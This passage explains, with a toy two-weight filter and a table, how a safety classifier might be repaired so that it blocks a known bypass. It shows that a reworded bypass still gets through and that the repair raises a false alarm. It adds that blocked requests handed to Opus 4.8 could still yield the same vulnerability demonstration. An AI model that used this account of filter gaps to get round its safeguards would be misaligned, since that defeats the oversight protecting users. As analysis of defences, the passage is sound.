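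Consider a toy filter with weights *w* = (1, 1) and a threshold of 3. The developer could catch a known bypass by lowering the threshold to 2.8, which widens the safety margin, or by keeping the threshold at 3 and repairing the weights to (1.2, 0.9).

| Request | Hidden state | Original score | Threshold lowered to 2.8 | Score after repair | Result of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bypass | (2, 0.8) | 2.8 | Blocked | 3.12 | Blocked |
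| Listed debugging request | (0.9, 2) | 2.9 | Blocked | 2.88 | Allowed |
| Reworded bypass | (1.4, 1.3) | 2.7 | Allowed | 2.85 | Allowed |
| Unlisted harmless request | (2.5, 0.1) | 2.6 | Allowed | 3.09 | Blocked |

Moving the threshold can't separate the first two requests, because the harmless one scores higher. The repair separates them and guarantees both results, but it misses the reworded bypass and creates a false alarm on an unlisted request.

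The solver could have been most useful to Anthropic for dealing with false alarms. The July filter flagged more harmless coding requests, and ordinary training can't show whether that was necessary. Given a list of bypasses to block and coding requests to allow, a solver would either find last-layer weights that handle both or prove that none exist. If none exist, the developer would know that the filter's internal representation doesn't separate the two groups and that the earlier layers need retraining. A long list could also rule out a solution simply by having more requirements than there are weights to adjust.

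The certificate would remain valid only while the hidden states stayed the same. Anthropic's classifiers monitor the whole interaction, including the model's replies. If a filter processes randomly sampled replies, the exact exchanges on the list may never occur again. A filter that processes only the prompt avoids this problem but misses harm that appears only in the reply. Anthropic would also have had to solve for the last layer again when it updated its cybersecurity filter in September.

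If an attacker made a request that wasn't on the list, the filter would have no proved resistance to it, and neither would a repaired chat model. For listed requests, a certificate for the filter would have guaranteed that Fable 5 didn't answer, but the user might still have got the answer from Opus 4.8. When the July filter blocked a request, the software passed it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.
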